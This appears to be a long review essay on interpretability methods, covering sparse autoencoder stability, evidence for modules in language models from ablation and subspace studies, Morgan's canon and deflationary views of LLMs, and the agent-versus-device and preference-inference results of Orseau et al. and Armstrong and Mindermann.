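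Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in a smaller model. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries, and counted two entries as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, an entry recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Many recurred in nearly all of them, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing stable entries damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

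The unstable entries may still describe something real. In four dimensions, one dictionary could use four perpendicular directions, and another could use four different perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with all of the first four. No entries would match, but both dictionaries would describe the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in entries that did not recur individually but lay in a region of activation space that did.

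However, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance. A classifier trained to recognise unstable entries by their directions provides better evidence, because it worked almost as well on dictionaries from other runs.

Curved features could cause this kind of disagreement, because there are many ways to divide a curve into patches, but they may not be the main cause. The unstable entries in GPT-2 mostly responded to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words, which don't look much like the days, colours and temperatures that Bhalla and colleagues studied.

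### Is the second wave in crisis?

Sharkey (2025) argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that such anomalies had brought the field to a crisis. He used Thomas Kuhn's picture of science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework until unsolved anomalies make them question its foundations. On his account, researchers in the first wave of mechanistic interpretability looked for meaning in single neurons. In the second wave, they used superposition to explain why that had mostly failed, and turned to sparse dictionaries.

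Sharkey lists feature splitting and absorption, incomplete dictionaries and multidimensional features among the second wave's anomalies. He adds that researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature, and that the account does not explain the geometric arrangement of features. He argues that the partial solutions do not fit together. This is a stronger objection than the number of anomalies, because repairs that contradict each other can't all belong to one improved theory.

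Sharkey suggests starting from mechanisms in the weights instead. A feature would then be a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. The weights limit how far a mechanism can split, because the parts must add up to the original network, whereas a dictionary has no similar limit. Sharkey, who helped develop this approach, calls his diagnosis partly subjective and says only that the approach could in theory resolve the anomalies.

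Adam Shai commented on the post that decomposing weights did not sound very different from decomposing activations. He rewrote Sharkey's argument with "activation" in place of "parameter", and it read almost as well. He also suggested that researchers who call features fundamental usually mean representations that affect what the model does, so their view already includes mechanisms. Sharkey answered that he had not claimed to have a new paradigm, and that a method designed to fix the second wave's anomalies would naturally resemble second-wave methods.

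Shai is right that redefining "feature" achieves little by itself. But the requirement that the parts add up to the weights is a real difference, and it led to a prediction. Later experiments by Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey support that prediction, since the parts their method found, unlike those found by transcoders, did not keep splitting when they allowed it more of them.

### Tests of practical use

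A 2025 report by Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind was the last straw for Sharkey. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A simple linear probe, which learns one direction from labelled examples, performed better on unfamiliar prompts than probes that used dictionary entries, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 the team described a wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems with measurable practical results.

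*AxBench*, a benchmark from the same year, also ranked sparse autoencoders below simpler methods. Prompting worked best for steering a model towards a concept, and the difference between average activations was among the best methods for detecting one. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that the entries that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that produce it in the output. When they selected entries by their effect on the output, steering improved enough to compete with methods that learn from labelled examples.

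The reply rescues the dictionaries by adding a distinction, but anyone can check that distinction by measuring an entry's effect before using it. The reply also weakens the original idea that one entry stands for one concept throughout the model.

These results are evidence against dictionaries, but not against the idea that networks store useful information along directions. Linear probes and differences between averages are both directions, so these simple methods should also have failed if that idea were wrong.

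Good scores would not have settled the matter either. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose dictionary directions had to stay close to random starting points, or whose encoder or decoder kept its random weights. The best of these baselines nearly matched the ordinary autoencoders on three standard tests:

| Test | Baseline | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Describing when an entry is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
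| Detecting a concept from one entry | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact while sparing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

However, directions that are "close to random" can still be partly learned. They had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to the starting point. Completely fixed directions scored worse on the last test, at about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

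### Testing the repairs

The five tests for an added mechanism give different results for three of the repairs:

| Test | Several refusal directions | Combined entries in large dictionaries | Curved features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Shared and specific dictionary entries | Similar parts in smaller dictionaries | Steering between neighbouring values |
| New prediction | Ablating several directions does more than ablating one | Rewarding sparsity produces combinations | Unknown curves exist |
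| Selective damage | Partly passed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shorter description | Not measured | Shorter, but much less accurate | Not measured |
| Failed derivation from the simpler account | Yes, for ablation | No | Disputed |

Of the repairs, the claim that autoencoders combine features into single dictionary entries has the best record of prediction. Several researchers had argued that rewarding sparsity would cause this, and Leask and colleagues then found such combinations. The parts of the combined entries also resembled those in a dictionary with 3,072 entries trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Describing the large dictionary through these parts takes about 6% as many numbers as listing its directions, but loses 45% of the variation in those directions. This repair changes the account of the autoencoder but not the account of the network.

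The refusal directions only partly pass the damage test. Ablating one independent direction hardly changes the strength of another, but both control the same behaviour. A double dissociation would need two directions with different functions, such as recognising harm and producing a refusal.

Entries that cover the same curved feature should tend to be active together or to exclude each other, even if their directions are not similar. Bhalla and colleagues grouped entries by these patterns and recovered the known curves for temperature and colour. This also led them to a curve that nobody had identified before, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They offer it as a hypothesis, and it would be stronger evidence if moving along the curve made the model express more or less uncertainty.

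Whether curves show that the simpler account has failed depends on what that account has to explain. A dictionary of straight directions with enough entries can reconstruct a curve to any desired accuracy, but it does not explain why the entries for Wednesday and Thursday lie next to each other, or why all seven days form a loop.

The repairs have removed two parts of the programme's protective belt: the claim that each dictionary entry is one of the model's features, and the hope that a large enough dictionary would converge on the one correct list. The assumption that every feature has a single dimension is also in serious doubt. The core claim about addition has survived, but if any shape in activation space can count as a feature, the account rules out almost nothing.

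The version Bhalla and colleagues use could still be shown to be false. It describes activations as a sum of a few low-dimensional shapes, one for each concept present. If the shape for days changed whenever the text also mentioned a colour, this additive description would fail, and neither a larger dictionary nor a more complicated curve for days would repair it.

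## Do language models contain separate modules?

A module is a part of a system that carries out one function, and damaging it does little harm to the system's other functions. A language model might have separate modules for recognising a harmful request and refusing it, since these seem to be different jobs. An account with modules for grammar, arithmetic and reasoning about people posits more parts than one with a single general process. The extra parts are worth positing if each accounts for many tasks.

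The philosopher Jerry Fodor used "module" more strictly in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His modules work quickly and automatically on one kind of input. They are also encapsulated, meaning they have no access to most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor thought that perception and language comprehension were modular but that general reasoning was not, because people can draw on any of their beliefs when they reason about a problem.

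Most research on neural networks tests a weaker idea, functional specialisation, which requires only that some parts matter more for one kind of task than for others. Specialised parts can still share information freely, so a study that finds neurons specialised for reasoning contradicts Fodor only if it also shows that those neurons have no access to what the rest of the model represents.

### Evidence from damage

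If damage to one part of a brain impairs reading but not arithmetic, reading may just be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. Neuropsychologists therefore also look for damage to another part that impairs arithmetic but not reading, a pattern called a double dissociation. Difficulty can't explain both results, because each task would have to be harder than the other.

Double dissociations can also occur without modules. David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) examined an artificial network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from a word's spelling to its meaning, and another cleaned up rough patterns of meaning by pulling them towards familiar ones. Damage to the first set impaired the reading of abstract words more, while severe damage to the second impaired the reading of concrete words more. Yet the network used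 both sets for all words, and concrete words benefited more from the clean-up because they had richer meanings.

Something similar happens whenever two tasks use the same parts in different proportions. Suppose one task gets 70% of its signal from part A and 30% from part B, and another gets 30% from A and 70% from B. Damaging A hurts the first task more and damaging B hurts the second more, even though both tasks use both parts.

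Plaut also found that equally severe lesions could have different effects, depending on which connections they happened to destroy. A researcher who reported only the most striking pair of cases might therefore describe a double dissociation that most lesions don't produce. The evidence for modules is stronger when damage leaves the other function almost intact and when researchers report every lesion they made.

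### Forty-six tasks in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) made thousands of such lesions in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a network of areas in the human brain, although neuroscientists haven't directly tested many of the tasks in people.

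Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, Han and colleagues calculated a score:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would shift the model's preference between the two answers. A neuron that distinguishes "the keys" from "the key" but does not affect whether the model continues with "are" or "is" gets a low score. The researchers added up the scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

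The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both tasks' lists divided by the number on either list. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two lists of 2,000 neurons, that means about 460 shared neurons against about 120. Random lists of that length would share only a handful, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. Within a domain, more than three quarters of the neurons on one task's list are typically missing from another's.

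Han and colleagues used a clustering method to sort the tasks into four groups by overlap. These groups matched the four domains fairly well, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

They then took the top neurons for one task and ablated them while the model did another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. These averages cover every pair, so they don't depend on selecting striking cases. The pattern was similar in all six models.

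| Domain | Tasks | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on tasks in other domains | Loss from ablating other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The overall figure of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and so supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19. The social result is much weaker than the others. Ablating social neurons reduced performance by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points elsewhere, and neither this difference nor the one in the opposite direction was statistically significant.

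The language neurons show the cleanest double dissociation, but their function may be narrower than the label suggests. Five of the eight language tasks depend on whether a word is singular or plural, so a mechanism for grammatical number could produce much of the result. The reasoning problems also contain a lot of language, and solving them requires understanding it. If these neurons were responsible for that understanding, ablating them should have lowered scores in the other domains by more than half a point. They seem to help the model predict the right form of the next word.

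### Misleading neurons and removing them

These losses depend on how the researchers disturbed the neurons. They used activation patching, which replaced each neuron's activation with its activation from the alternative version of the problem. For example, while the model worked on 86 + 15, a neuron would get its activation from 86 + 16. This can push the model towards a wrong answer, which is worse than only removing information.

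This test also hardly affects neurons that respond the same way to both versions. Both sums have the same grammar, so neurons that track grammar would keep nearly the same activations. The test might miss them even if the model needed them for arithmetic.

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using average activations and zeros. The losses on tasks in other domains stayed below one point on average, which supports the separation. But the losses within domains shrank too, from 32.9 points to 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros in formal reasoning, and from 14.9 points to 1.8 with averages and 3.7 with zeros in physical reasoning. Removing a module for physical reasoning should hurt performance on physical problems much more than that. Perhaps other parts compensate, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small, or perhaps most of the computation takes place outside the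 top 0.1% of neurons.

### The other 99.9%

Varying the threshold gives some idea of what the top 0.1% leaves out. In the same model, again using activations from the alternative problem, ablating more neurons had these effects:

| Neurons ablated | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
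| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

Raising the cut-off from the top 0.1% of neurons to the top 5% more than doubles the damage within a domain, which means that much of what a domain relies on lies outside the top 0.1%. Damage to other domains grows about eightfold. Across all six models, the overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between domains at the strictest cut-off and only 1.4 times at the loosest. Some of that decline occurs because longer lists share more neurons by chance, but chance overlap doesn't explain why the damage spreads. The most important neurons for a domain are fairly specialised, while many of the less important ones serve several domains.

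The analysis also omits the attention heads, which move information between words, and it scores neurons only at the last token before the answer. In a story where Ali looks for a candle and finds it outside, a model may infer what Ali believes while processing the story, so that only the conclusion reaches the last token. The lists would then miss the earlier processing, whether it came from a module for reasoning about beliefs or from a general process for following stories.

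### Two controls

Tasks in the same domain might use the same neurons only because they often share vocabulary. To check this, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. With the best of four similarity measures, this grouping had an agreement of only 0.39 with the four domains, half that of the grouping by neurons. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This excess was smallest for the measure that compares whole sentences, which suggests that meaning accounts for some of the overlap but not all.

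The other control was GPT-2 small, which handles most of the language tasks but hardly any of the reasoning tasks. If the tasks or the scoring method had created the four domains, the same domains should have appeared in GPT-2 too. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between domains, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks, and that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

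GPT-2's failure is useful evidence, but it doesn't separate reasoning from producing particular kinds of answer. The model mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so it lacked whatever turns the difference between them into different answers. In a more capable model, arithmetic tasks might share neurons that raise the scores of numbers, and emotion tasks might share ones that raise the scores of words like "proud" and "sad". Those neurons would be specialised in kinds of answer, not kinds of reasoning. Comparing prompts doesn't rule this out, because the prompts don't contain the answers.

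This explanation is probably incomplete, since some of the logic and code problems in the formal domain have words as answers. A direct test would use problems that need the same reasoning but have a different kind of answer. If neurons found using ordinary sums do arithmetic, then ablating them should also make the model worse at answering yes or no to "Is 86 + 15 more than 100?".

### Modules that are not groups of neurons

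Two functions can be separate even though every neuron takes part in both. Suppose one task needs a signal a, another needs a signal b, and two neurons carry mixtures of them:

first neuron = a + b

second neuron = a − b

Two neurons might carry a + b and a − b, where one task uses signal a and a second task uses signal b. Ablating either neuron damages both signals. But a researcher can calculate a as half the sum of the activations and b as half their difference, set a to zero, and convert the result back into activations. The neurons then carry b and −b, which preserves the signal that the second task uses.

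Here the directions for a and b are perpendicular, so rotating the axes separates them. If the neurons' activations were 2a + b and a + 2b, the directions would not be perpendicular and no rotation could separate them. A more general linear transformation still could. For example, doubling the first neuron's activation, subtracting the second's and dividing by three gives a.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels of modularity on this basis. Functions may occupy separate neurons, separate subspaces after a rotation, or separate subspaces after a general linear transformation. (A subspace is the set of all combinations of some directions.) The researchers train a transformation to divide a network's activations into one subspace for each of two functions and a remainder. In recurrent networks, which process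 an input step by step, they then ablate each subspace and calculate a double dissociation index:

index = smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss

In one experiment, ten networks received two streams of noisy numbers, one representing motion and the other colour. A cue indicated whether to report the sign of the motion signal or the colour signal. The networks were right 87% of the time on both tasks. Ablating the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 51% for motion, close to guessing, and 84% for colour. Ablating the colour subspace reduced it to 56% for colour and 85% for motion. The index is the smaller loss on the targeted task minus the larger loss on the other task, or zero if the result is negative. Here the losses were 31.4 and 3.6 points, so the index was about 0.28. Ablating single neurons or rotated subspaces gave an index close to zero.

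Saha and colleagues also trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks. One task was to respond in the opposite direction from a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used neurons with an activation function called softplus, which stays near zero for strongly negative inputs. Others used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. The index for this pair of tasks was:

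| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Other researchers had found no clear groups of specialised neurons in tanh networks. That finding was correct, but the conclusion that the networks had no modules relied on the wrong level of description.

### Can a transformation find separation anywhere?

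The transformation is trained to find the distinction that it then appears to reveal, so it might be able to separate any two functions. The training procedure also favours more flexible transformations, because it starts the linear transformation from the best rotation and keeps the version that scores highest during training. But the index is calculated on new trials, where a more flexible transformation can still do worse, as it did slightly in the softplus networks.

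The controls largely answer this objection for recurrent networks. In the networks that judged motion and colour, random transformations had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for trained transformations that stretched the activations by the same amounts. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the correct answers before training, the index was 0.01. They also tried to separate tasks that shared a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The highest index for any such pair was about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings.

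The motion and colour functions shared some machinery, though. When the researchers ablated the remainder, accuracy fell to about 72% on both tasks. An explanation with a motion module and a colour module would therefore need to include that shared machinery.

The results for vision and language models rest on different evidence. The abstract describes them as dissociations under ablation, but Saha and colleagues evaluated these subspaces by retrieval, searching each one for the images or sentences closest to a given example and checking which properties they shared with it. In Pythia-410M, for example, searches in the meaning subspace returned a sentence with the same grammatical structure only about 6% as often as searches in the grammar subspace. Searches in the grammar subspace returned a paraphrase about a third as often as those in the meaning subspace.

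Retrieving two kinds of information separately from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses them separately. In the recurrent networks, a standard method identified one direction that predicted the motion and another that predicted the colour, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks therefore didn't depend on those directions to use the information.

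Shuffled labels destroyed the separation in a vision model too. The method also failed to separate a digit image's content from the digit's category, which is the correct result because the content determines the category. The method therefore needs two distinct properties, but many pairs of properties are distinct. If activations record both a sentence's length and its topic, the same training might well separate them, and few people would conclude that the model has a length module. Saha and colleagues did not run these controls on language models. They regard tests of behaviour as the natural next step for both vision and language.

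Brain scans provide some independent support. The style subspace of vision models better predicted activity in early visual areas, and the content subspace better predicted activity in areas involved in recognising objects. The subspaces therefore capture a distinction that exists outside the training data, but this doesn't show how the models use it.

### Finding groups before functions

Han et al. and Saha et al. chose the functions first, then looked for matching parts. Researchers can also start by dividing up the network. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats neurons as points and weights as links between them, then looks for clusters with few links to the rest of the network. Training had removed weak connections from the pruned networks, many of which were easier to divide than all 320 versions with randomly shuffled weights. Even so, the paper calls the networks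 "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that trained networks were typically easier to divide into clusters than untrained ones, and often easier than networks with the same weights randomly shuffled. Training may therefore encourage some separation in a network's connections.

The way neurons are connected doesn't by itself show what functions they perform. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from the modularity of systems that engineers build from functional parts. A cluster of closely connected neurons might do several jobs, or share one job with other clusters. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) studies function more directly, using learned masks to identify the weights that perform a particular function.

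In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted neurons and sample texts into groups at the same time. They looked for groups of neurons that were especially active on matching groups of texts, and favored groups of similar size. They divided the neurons of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model into ten groups. A simple classifier given only the activity of each group identified a text's category about 75% of the time, compared with 71% for groups from a standard clustering method.

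The groups evidently reflect something about the texts, but the analyst chooses how many there are. Yu and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20. In a smaller Qwen model, one of the 10 groups covered programming. With 20 groups, programming was split among several, including one for debugging and one for software systems. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions. It may be one, but more groups will always allow finer distinctions, and larger sparse autoencoders also split features into narrower versions.

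The method also requires every neuron to belong to exactly one group and every group to have members, so a request for ten modules would return ten even if the network had none. Its score cannot determine the right number either, because the part that rewards balance shrinks as the groups get smaller. One possible solution is to add a group only if it shortens the total description of the activations, including the errors. Yu and colleagues judged their groups by activity and classification, so ablation would further test whether each group performs the function in its label.

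### When "module" says more

Translating a sentence and adding two numbers are unlikely to use exactly the same neurons, so almost any network will use partly different neurons for different tasks. Calling some of those neurons a module adds a prediction about tasks nobody has tried yet. Damaging those neurons should impair a new task that needs the module's function, even if the task's wording and answers are unfamiliar, and should largely spare other tasks.

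The experiments by Han and colleagues partly meet this standard, because the neurons they found using one task predicted which other tasks the model would do worse on. The case is strongest for language, where AlKhamissi and others (2025) had already located neurons by comparing activity under different conditions and shown that ablating them harmed performance on language tasks. Han and colleagues report that this approach had mixed results for reasoning. Their own evidence is substantial for formal reasoning, more modest for physical reasoning and inconclusive for social reasoning.

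A module should also shorten the explanation. If each domain had one fixed set of neurons, four lists could replace the 46 task lists. But a task's list contains only about 23% of the neurons on another list from the same domain, so four lists would leave out most of what distinguishes the tasks. Longer lists would capture more of the neurons that matter, but they would also include many that are also needed for other domains. For now, "specialised neurons within a largely shared system" describes the reasoning results better than "separate modules". That could change if researchers found a set of neurons or a subspace whose removal nearly eliminated physical reasoning, across many kinds of question and answer, while leaving arithmetic and social reasoning almost untouched.

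## Should behaviour be explained by the least sophisticated process that could produce it?

Neurons that a model needs to answer questions about people might compute what a character in a story believes, or they might only make words that usually follow such stories more likely. Many researchers would assume the less sophisticated process until something rules it out. In animal psychology this rule is known as Morgan's canon, after the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who wrote in 1894 that nobody should attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. His dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first done this by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, though a visitor might have thought that it understood latches.

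Psychologists often treat Morgan's canon as a version of Ockham's razor, but *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* calls this a misrepresentation. Morgan warned that a simple explanation need not be true. He noted that explanations often seem simple because they credit an animal with familiar human traits.

An explanation that uses a lower process can be more complex than one that uses a higher process. For the chimpanzees that learned to reach where experimenters could not see, suppose that each learned response takes 40 bits to describe, and a general ability to work out what others can see takes 1,000. For ten situations, the responses take 400 bits, so they are both the lower explanation and the shorter one. For a hundred situations, they take 4,000 bits, so the general ability is much shorter, although it is still the higher explanation. The canon favours the hundred responses as long as they could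 produce the behaviour. Similarly, if recalling an answer is a lower process than calculating one, the canon favours explaining the adding model's answers by 10,000 stored sums rather than by column addition.

Sober has also pointed out that attributing fewer mental processes to chimpanzees may require assuming more evolutionary changes. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, so an explanation in which both inherited an ability may need fewer changes than one in which only humans have it.

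### Morgan's own argument

Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace the canon to two assumptions about evolution. Morgan thought that any organism with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces all the useful behaviour, the higher one would add no advantage and so would not have evolved. This is why anyone applying Morgan's canon concludes that the higher faculty is absent instead of suspending judgement. Philosophers have generally considered his argument fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober disagree, although their main aim is to explain the argument's place in his thinking.

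On this reconstruction, the argument supports denying that an animal has a higher faculty only if a lower one covers everything for which the higher one would have been useful. Explaining a single action by the lower faculty is not enough, because a dog that could reason might benefit from reasoning while hunting and then use the same ability on a latch.

The argument for preferring the least sophisticated process applies even less well to neural networks. A network that adds numbers column by column need not also store a table of answers, so a more sophisticated process doesn't imply a less sophisticated one. Training favours changes that reduce errors, but that doesn't guarantee every part is indispensable, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small show. A general mechanism can also help by replacing a hundred habits that would each have worked.

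The canon also biases researchers towards missing faculties that are really there, a point that *Adjudicating and Interpretating Morgan's Canons* cites from Sober. According to Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon*, the principle still strongly influences research into animal minds despite many such criticisms.

### "It only predicts the next token"

The canon's counterpart for language models is the deflationary view that they only predict tokens or match patterns. Pre-training provides a good argument for this view, because a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people who had beliefs, goals and feelings. A model that reproduced the patterns in this text would write as if it had beliefs, goals and feelings too, whether or not it did. Its words are therefore much weaker evidence of a mind than similar behaviour would be in an animal,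 which has not learned from human writing.

The deflationary view also explains some strange mistakes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions models that claimed 9.11 is greater than 9.9, miscounted the Rs in "strawberry" and gave bizarre answers to altered versions of famous riddles. A model that matches a riddle's familiar wording is likely to repeat the familiar answer even after a change that makes it wrong, which a model working through the riddle should notice.

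Researchers may also use human terms too readily. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that such terms are common and becoming more so. They argue that the assumptions behind these terms are often useful but can hold research back. One example is the assumption that models must reason in natural language.

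Saying that a language model "only predicts tokens" describes the training task, not the mechanism that performs it. Similarly, knowing that natural selection favours reproduction doesn't explain how a bat finds its way in the dark. Prediction is also only part of the task, because developers then post-train their models, reinforcing helpful and accurate answers.

Marks and colleagues give the example of predicting the rest of a worked solution to 347 × 28. There are only 81,000 ways to multiply a three-digit number by a two-digit one, so a model might have stored all the answers. But there are about 8 × 10^19 ways to multiply two ten-digit numbers, far more than any training text could contain, so a model that reliably got unfamiliar ones right would have to be calculating somehow. Marks and colleagues overstate the case when they claim that this kind of prediction requires understanding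 the standard algorithm. Some language models seem to add by combining many rough rules, so accurate prediction requires some mechanism, but it need not be the standard algorithm.

"Pattern matching" describes a mechanism, but vaguely. The pattern might be a sequence of words or the rule for carrying a one in addition. If every regularity counts as a pattern, no result could count against the claim that a model is matching patterns. The claim becomes testable when its supporters specify the patterns, for instance by predicting that a model will fail whenever a riddle's wording stays familiar but its logic changes.

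Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, identify two ways to underestimate a model. The first, auxiliary oversight, is overlooking some other factor that prevents a competent model from performing well. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may be able to count, but it receives the word as one or more tokens rather than ten letters. The second, mechanistic chauvinism, is refusing to accept a strategy as real competence because people don't use it, such as denying that a network can add even though it does so with Fourier transforms.

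Blaming auxiliary factors can be ad hoc too, since a determined defender could find one for every failure. The defence needs a test that removes the factor. If the model still miscounts when it is given the letters one at a time, tokens do not fully explain the failure.

### Agents and devices

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that plays well without looking ahead. Describing how the network responds to every position would require a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. So a description that attributes a more sophisticated process can be the simpler one, even for a system that only reacts.

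Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use this example to introduce a way of scoring the two kinds of description. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical workings and explaining it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A device hypothesis states how the system responds to its inputs. An agent hypothesis states a goal and assumes that the system tends to choose the best action for reaching it, with some errors. If agents and devices are equally probable at the start, then

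P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability that the agent hypotheses give to the behaviour, and D is the average for the device hypotheses.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it responds only to its last move and to whatever is in front of it, which still allows about 3 × 10^14 fixed sets of responses. If it is an agent, its goal is to reach one particular balloon, so there are four possible goals. Each kind of hypothesis receives a score which, converted into bits, gives the length of a record of the triangle's moves under that kind of hypothesis. Each bit of difference doubles the odds in favour of the kind with the shorter record.

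| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (fixed goal) | 93 | 133 |
| The same moves (goal can change) | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random | 204 | 208 |

Letting the goal change is an added mechanism, and it reverses the conclusion about one path. An agent that could adopt a new goal at every step without penalty would fit almost any path, but Orseau and colleagues made changes of goal improbable, and increasingly improbable as the path went on. If the goal never changes, allowing for changes adds less than seven bits to a record of 100 moves. On the path where the triangle changed direction, allowing for them saved 89 bits.

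The verdicts depend on which hypotheses the researchers included. The triangle that turned at walls might have scored better as an agent if avoiding walls had been one of the four goals. The scores also include a penalty for an agent's goal but none for the planning that turns the goal into moves. Orseau and colleagues recognise that this could make everything look like an agent, and for one version of their method they suggest doubling the penalty. They present the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge. It measures which description is more efficient, not whether anything inside the system represents a goal.

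### Goals and planning errors

Suppose a chess player usually makes good moves but sometimes blunders. The natural explanation is that she wants to win but sometimes overlooks things. This explanation combines a reward function R, which specifies how much she wants each action in each situation, with a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her errors and biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation. An explanation fits if p(R) = π.

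Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe three degenerate explanations that also fit every move she would ever make:

- She wants nothing. Her planner produces π whatever the reward function is, and the reward function is zero everywhere.
- She is perfectly rational and wants exactly the moves she makes, including the blunders. Each of those moves has a reward of 1 and every other move 0, and her planner picks the highest reward.
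- She is perfectly irrational and dislikes every move she makes. Each of those moves has a reward of −1 and every other move 0, and her planner picks the lowest reward.

It would be natural to expect a preference for simplicity to rule these out. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that they are among the simplest explanations available. They measure complexity, K, by the length of the shortest program. Given any pair (p, R) that fits, the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward function" produces π. Given π, a few more short instructions produce each degenerate pair. If all these instructions take at most c bits, then

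K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

This is true for every pair that fits, including the simplest. So if the simplest explanation of the player takes 5,000 bits and c is 100, each degenerate one takes at most 5,100 bits.

We can also reverse her goal. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. "She wants to win and makes certain mistakes" is therefore almost exactly as simple as "she wants to lose but plans as if she wanted the opposite". Watching more games wouldn't help, because the result holds even if the observer already knows her whole policy.

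Like other description lengths, these depend on the choice of language, and the proof requires one in which those instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the natural explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, the simplest explanations are wrong, and even if they are not, the degenerate explanations are still about as simple as the natural one.

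Other versions of simplicity don't solve the problem. If computing time counts towards complexity, the explanation that the player wants nothing is still as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but not a mixture in which she wants nothing in some situations and wants to do exactly what she does in the others.

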